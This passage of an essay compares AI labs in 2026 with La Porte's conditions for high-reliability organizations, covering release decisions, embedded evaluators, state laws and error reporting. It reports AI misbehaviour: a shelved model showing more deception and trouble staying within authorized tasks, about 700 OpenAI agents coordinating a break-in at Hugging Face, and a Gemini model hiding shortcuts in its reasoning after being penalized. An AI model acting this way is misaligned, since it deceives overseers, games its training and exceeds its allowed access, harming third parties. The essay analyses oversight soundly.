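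This is a stronger objection to the label than to La Porte's argument. He meant failures that society fears, so the chemical plant would not count as an HRO. The label is still confusing when operators break a rule to prevent an accident, which HRO researchers called reliable and Dulac and colleagues call "unreliable but safe". Dulac and colleagues prefer the term "safety culture", though they concede that other organizations can and should copy much of what the Berkeley group saw on the carriers. The distinction between reliability and safety matters more for AI because the specification is so hard to get right. A lab has to find out whether a high score means what it hoped, while everyone on a carrier can see whether a plane has stopped on the deck.

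### How tightly coupled the work is

Leveson and colleagues also object that the systems the Berkeley group studied were loosely coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits how they interact, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay its aircraft or send them elsewhere. If this is right, the studies offer little evidence about technologies that leave no time to correct a mistake.

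One possible reply is that controllers maintain this slack by keeping aircraft apart minute by minute, so the loose coupling is partly their achievement. A plane about to hit the arresting wire also has very little slack. Coupling is also hard to judge independently of the safety record, and Perrow admitted that he might have inferred it partly from how often systems had accidents. Leveson and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by pointing to features of the design. Their objection is strong for air traffic control but weaker for deck landings.

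AI development is loosely coupled in some places and tightly coupled in others. Training a large model takes long enough for people to pause and inspect it, and a lab can release the model to a few users first. Once many agents act quickly on the same systems, people may have no time to intervene. Critch and Krueger compare this to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms interacted and disrupted the stock market. Like the designers of air traffic control, a lab can limit what its agents may do and build in delays, though this makes the agents less useful.

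Coupling also affects who should be able to stop the work. Any sailor may halt a carrier landing. Leveson and colleagues explain that this works because there is usually little traffic nearby, so breaking off is almost always safe. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly toward a plane taking off from a crossing runway. Pausing a training run is more like the carrier case, since nobody depends on the unfinished model. Switching off a model that many organizations rely on may not be safe. Critch and Krueger compare this to a hospital, where one doctor can take a sick day but all of them can't at once. Letting anyone stop the work therefore transfers well to training and release, but less well to models already in use.

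### What a clean record can show

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a lab has released 30 models and none has caused a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the chance of catastrophe per release is about

$$\frac{3}{30} = 10\%.$$

A lab whose true risk of catastrophe was 5% per release would still have a 21% chance ($0.95^{30}$) of getting through all 30 safely. A lab would need about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe to bring the bound down to one in a thousand.

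Even this is too generous, because the risk is not the same for every release. A more capable model may carry a risk that no earlier model had. Barkett and colleagues argue that in practice people draw the opposite lesson, so each generation released without disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter standards. They also admit that the evidence so far fits organizations that are learning and organizations that are drifting toward failure equally well.

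If we counted conversations instead of releases, a billion without a catastrophe would put the upper bound on the risk at three in a billion per conversation, but only if the conversations were independent. They aren't, because they all share one model. We also couldn't infer much from that figure about the next model or about many copies acting together. Navaie makes the more general point that no finite set of tests can settle how often a capable system will fail, because the range of possible inputs is effectively unlimited.

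Aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by flying alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers instead rely on well-defined failure modes, past failure rates and systems that behave much the same from year to year. Navaie says that alignment has none of these, and so uses the aviation figure only as an analogy for the principle that a safety claim needs stronger evidence when the failure it rules out would be worse and harder to reverse.

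Critch and Krueger ask whether people could be reliable enough to run "prepotent" AI safely "over the indefinite future". They define prepotent AI as AI that would change the world at least as much as humanity has, in a way that people could not stop. Based on Perrow's theory, they expect catastrophe if AI turns the world into one complex, tightly coupled system. La Porte's essay suggests that well-managed hazardous systems can run for decades without a catastrophe, but the indefinite future is much longer. An organization with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year has a 90% chance of getting through a century, but only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand years.

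Prepotent AI, which by definition nobody could stop, would also rule out the sailor's authority to stop the work. Critch and Krueger think many people would see trying to build it as an unnecessary risk. They ask, much as La Porte asked engineers, why developers would not build highly beneficial AI that people can still control.

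## How AI labs compare with La Porte's conditions in 2026

The comparison with HROs suits only part of an AI lab's work, mainly securing model weights, approving releases and monitoring use. Even for that work, it is hard to judge how well the labs meet La Porte's conditions. The Berkeley researchers watched people at work for years, while public knowledge of AI labs comes mostly from company announcements, news reports and short visits by outsiders. Much less is public about Google DeepMind than about Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is often unknown whether Google DeepMind meets a condition.

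### Safety and production

An HRO cares about safety as much as output, and the best test of this is what it does when the two conflict. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

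OpenAI deserves credit for canceling a scheduled release. But it released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and outsiders can't easily tell whether its engineers solved the problem quickly or the company settled for a smaller improvement than it wanted.

Anthropic held back at an earlier stage by delaying its next model's pretraining, the first major part of training, from November to January, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to alignment and related projects. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. An HRO has to act this way because it can't wait for an accident before being cautious.

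The delay may still be smaller than it seems. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposts a passage in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Nobody outside the company can rule that out, though it wouldn't explain why so many people changed jobs.

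Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This may be partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. But the company's stated aim was to improve alignment and protect the weights better before training a stronger model. Six weeks of security work could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

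In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. This is compatible with La Porte's condition, since an HRO also has to keep producing. It remains unclear how bad the evidence would have to be before Anthropic stopped.

### Competence, slack and fast growth

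AI labs employ very skilled researchers, but La Porte's conditions also include skill at running a hazardous system, which an organization maintains through constant training. Fast growth makes that skill harder to maintain. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

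Revenue can grow much faster than staff, so these figures do not show how many of Anthropic's employees are new. A simple calculation shows why it matters. Suppose an organization multiplies its staff by $g$ in a year while a fraction $l$ of the original staff leaves. At the end of the year, the share of people with less than a year's experience there is

$$1-\frac{1-l}{g}.$$

An aircraft carrier stays the same size and replaces its crew about every forty months, so about 30% of the crew is new each year. A hypothetical lab that doubles its staff in a year and loses 10% of its original employees would end the year with 55% newcomers. The carriers also had chief petty officers who had learned the same norms on similar ships, whereas a newcomer to an AI lab may come from an ordinary software company, where it makes sense to release a product and fix it later.

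Growth doesn't necessarily bring slack either. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, or roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The payments are spread over time and revenue may keep rising, but commitments this large leave less room for a long safety delay. Still, Anthropic must have some slack, because it moved 100 people away from its main product.

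The clearest evidence on redundancy comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, about 700 of its agents, which it had meant to isolate from one another, coordinated a break-in over several days at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In an organization with good backups, a second barrier stops what gets past the first. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI, in its own report on the incident, promised good practical improvements to supervision, infrastructure and incident response. A few months without another incident would be weak evidence that these improvements work.

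### Who can stop the work

In an HRO, authority moves to the people who know most about the problem, and on a carrier any sailor can halt a landing. Little public evidence shows who can stop a training run or a release at any of the three labs. Jain's role in explaining why OpenAI shelved its model suggests safety staff there have some standing with senior management, but it doesn't show whether a junior engineer who noticed the same problem could have stopped the release.

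*High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the people who are best at designing AI may not be the ones who think most carefully about security and alignment. Deferring to expertise therefore doesn't help much until a lab has decided which expertise counts.

### Reporting errors

Google disclosed a training error in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). During one run, it accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. La Porte similarly expected employees to hide their mistakes when managers punish people for making them.

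The disclosure helps other labs avoid the same error, and Google could easily have withheld it. But it is only weak evidence that Google meets La Porte's condition that an organization rewards the individual who reports a mistake, because a company can publish a lesson and still treat the person who found it badly.

OpenAI's treatment of individuals is in dispute. In October 2026 it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said that the researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July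 break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared. An organization that handles dangerous information needs rules about sharing it, and the sailor who won a commendation for reporting a lost tool had told superiors on the same ship, not outsiders. But the three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If colleagues now think that talking to an outside investigator could get them fired, they will be more careful about what they say, even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

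Anthropic publishes risk reports, and METR has reviewed several of them. Like Google's disclosure, this is evidence of how open the company is with the public, but it doesn't show how the company treats employees who admit mistakes.

### Culture and the time it takes to change

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models were safe to release. Some of these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

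The Berkeley researchers found constant doubt at their sites and thought it helped keep them safe, so this worry does not necessarily count against the labs. But the operators they studied had doubts about a system they could run, while some lab employees doubt that anyone can run theirs safely. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. One would expect doubts this serious to change what an HRO does, and it is too early to know how much they will change what the labs do.

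People also disagree about what good practice can achieve. Amodei thinks the risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls this an "operational excellence" theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it without much argument. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standard woefully inadequate for superintelligence. The dispute resembles the one between the Berkeley group and Perrow, except that neither side can yet point to a long record of operation.

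Even a lab that wanted to become an HRO would need time. The LessWrong post describes a hospital that ran a program borrowing HRO principles and reported that its serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. The hospital counted an event as serious if a departure from the standard of care reached a patient and caused more than minor or minimal temporary harm.

The post's author found a fall to zero hard to believe, partly because "standard of care" is vague. Some of the decline could also be a decline in reporting, because the hospital had no formal process for training physicians to report and nurses usually entered reports for them. The author nevertheless later treated the program as a rough lower bound on how long such a change of culture takes.

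An AI lab may need longer than a hospital, because a hospital usually finds out fairly soon when it has hurt a patient, while AI researchers often take longer to learn that they were wrong. AI technology also changes faster. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from hardly being able to program to producing most of the leading AI companies' software. A nine-year program begun at the start of that period would still have five years left.

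### Watchers and their access

La Porte doubted that internal habits last without outside watchers, and the investigation of the July break-in shows how much a few outsiders can add. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research produced *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days on site at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's own report mostly confirmed what people already knew, and he found the METR report far more revealing.

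But these investigators came by invitation after the failure and stayed less than a week, whereas American nuclear plants have resident inspectors. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing a finished model could not have caught the July incident, which arose much earlier in development. Watchers of AI labs therefore need access during training and internal use, as well as shortly before release.

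Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in providing it. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which Anthropic published in October, announced that a METR team had begun work with access like an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto the team's published conclusions. But it can require the six evaluators to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since details of a weakness could help an attacker, but the power to remove findings gives Anthropic some control over what the public learns about the company.

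OpenAI named four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access", according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Another, Transluce, will spend six weeks reviewing the company's internal alignment tests, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo can tell the public about the limits on its work, which is valuable because readers can then judge how much its findings cover.

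NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised on September 12. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but also says the pilot falls short of that promise. La Porte wanted leaders to make commitments that later critics could use against them, and critics had to use Altman's promise this way after only two months.

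Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that giving evaluators this access may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Nuclear inspectors are backed by a regulator that can order a plant to shut down. METR and Apollo can publish their findings, which may embarrass a lab, but the lab still decides how to respond.

There is also no settled way to pay for evaluation, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. That would pay for many more evaluators, but a business partner is less independent than a public inspector.

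Google signed a White House accord on AI safety in September, as Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Google's signature doesn't show that outsiders have the kind of access to Google DeepMind that METR has to Anthropic.

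### Whether society forbids failure

State laws provide watchers that the labs can't dismiss. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that, from January 2027, New York will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

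These laws should give regulators more timely information, but the penalties are small for companies of this size. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. The laws mostly require developers to describe their precautions and report what goes wrong, but don't make permission to operate depend on a clean record.

Government testers can also find dangers before an accident does. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access. The institute had also turned off the models' safeguards. The result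 is still the kind of early sign of danger that La Porte wanted watchers to have.

Courts may add some pressure after a failure. On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the July break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Three days later, President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). Earlier that month, he had said guardrails were acceptable if they did not leave the United States far behind China.

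Amodei has asked for more outside pressure, including laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. This fits La Porte's view that outside pressure protects spending on safety. A law would also bind competitors, so a careful company would be at less of a disadvantage.

So far, society has not imposed a no-failure rule on AI labs. OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July, and OpenAI released a more capable model in November. The company faces a lawsuit, more scrutiny and some damage to its reputation, much like a hospital that stays open after harming a patient. The July break-in was not a catastrophe, and a worse failure might bring a much harsher response. But unlike the organizations La Porte studied, AI labs mostly do not feel society's pressure to avoid failure before a disaster happens.

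### The conditions side by side

The verdicts below are based on public evidence up to early December 2026. "Partly met" means a lab has taken a real step that falls well short of what La Porte described.

| Condition | Main evidence | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety equal to production | Anthropic delayed training; OpenAI shelved a model | Partly met | Partly met | Unknown |
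| Competence and continuous training | Skilled researchers, but little evidence on training for hazards | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Redundancy and slack | Anthropic moved staff to alignment but has huge spending commitments; OpenAI's barriers failed in July | Partly met | Unmet in July, unknown since | Unknown |
| Authority moves to the most skilled | Little evidence of who can stop the work | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
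| Rewarded error reporting | Google disclosed a training error; OpenAI and three researchers dispute why it fired them | Unknown | Unknown | Partly met |
| Culture of reliability | Many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI fear their strongest models | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Strong watchers | State laws, government testers and nonprofits, with limited power to stop a lab | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
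| Channels to watchers | METR works inside Anthropic; OpenAI has a narrower pilot | Partly met | Partly met | Unknown |
| Credible, timely information | Incident reporting laws and published reports, though labs control much of the information | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Society requires no failure | OpenAI kept operating and releasing models after the July break-in | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet |
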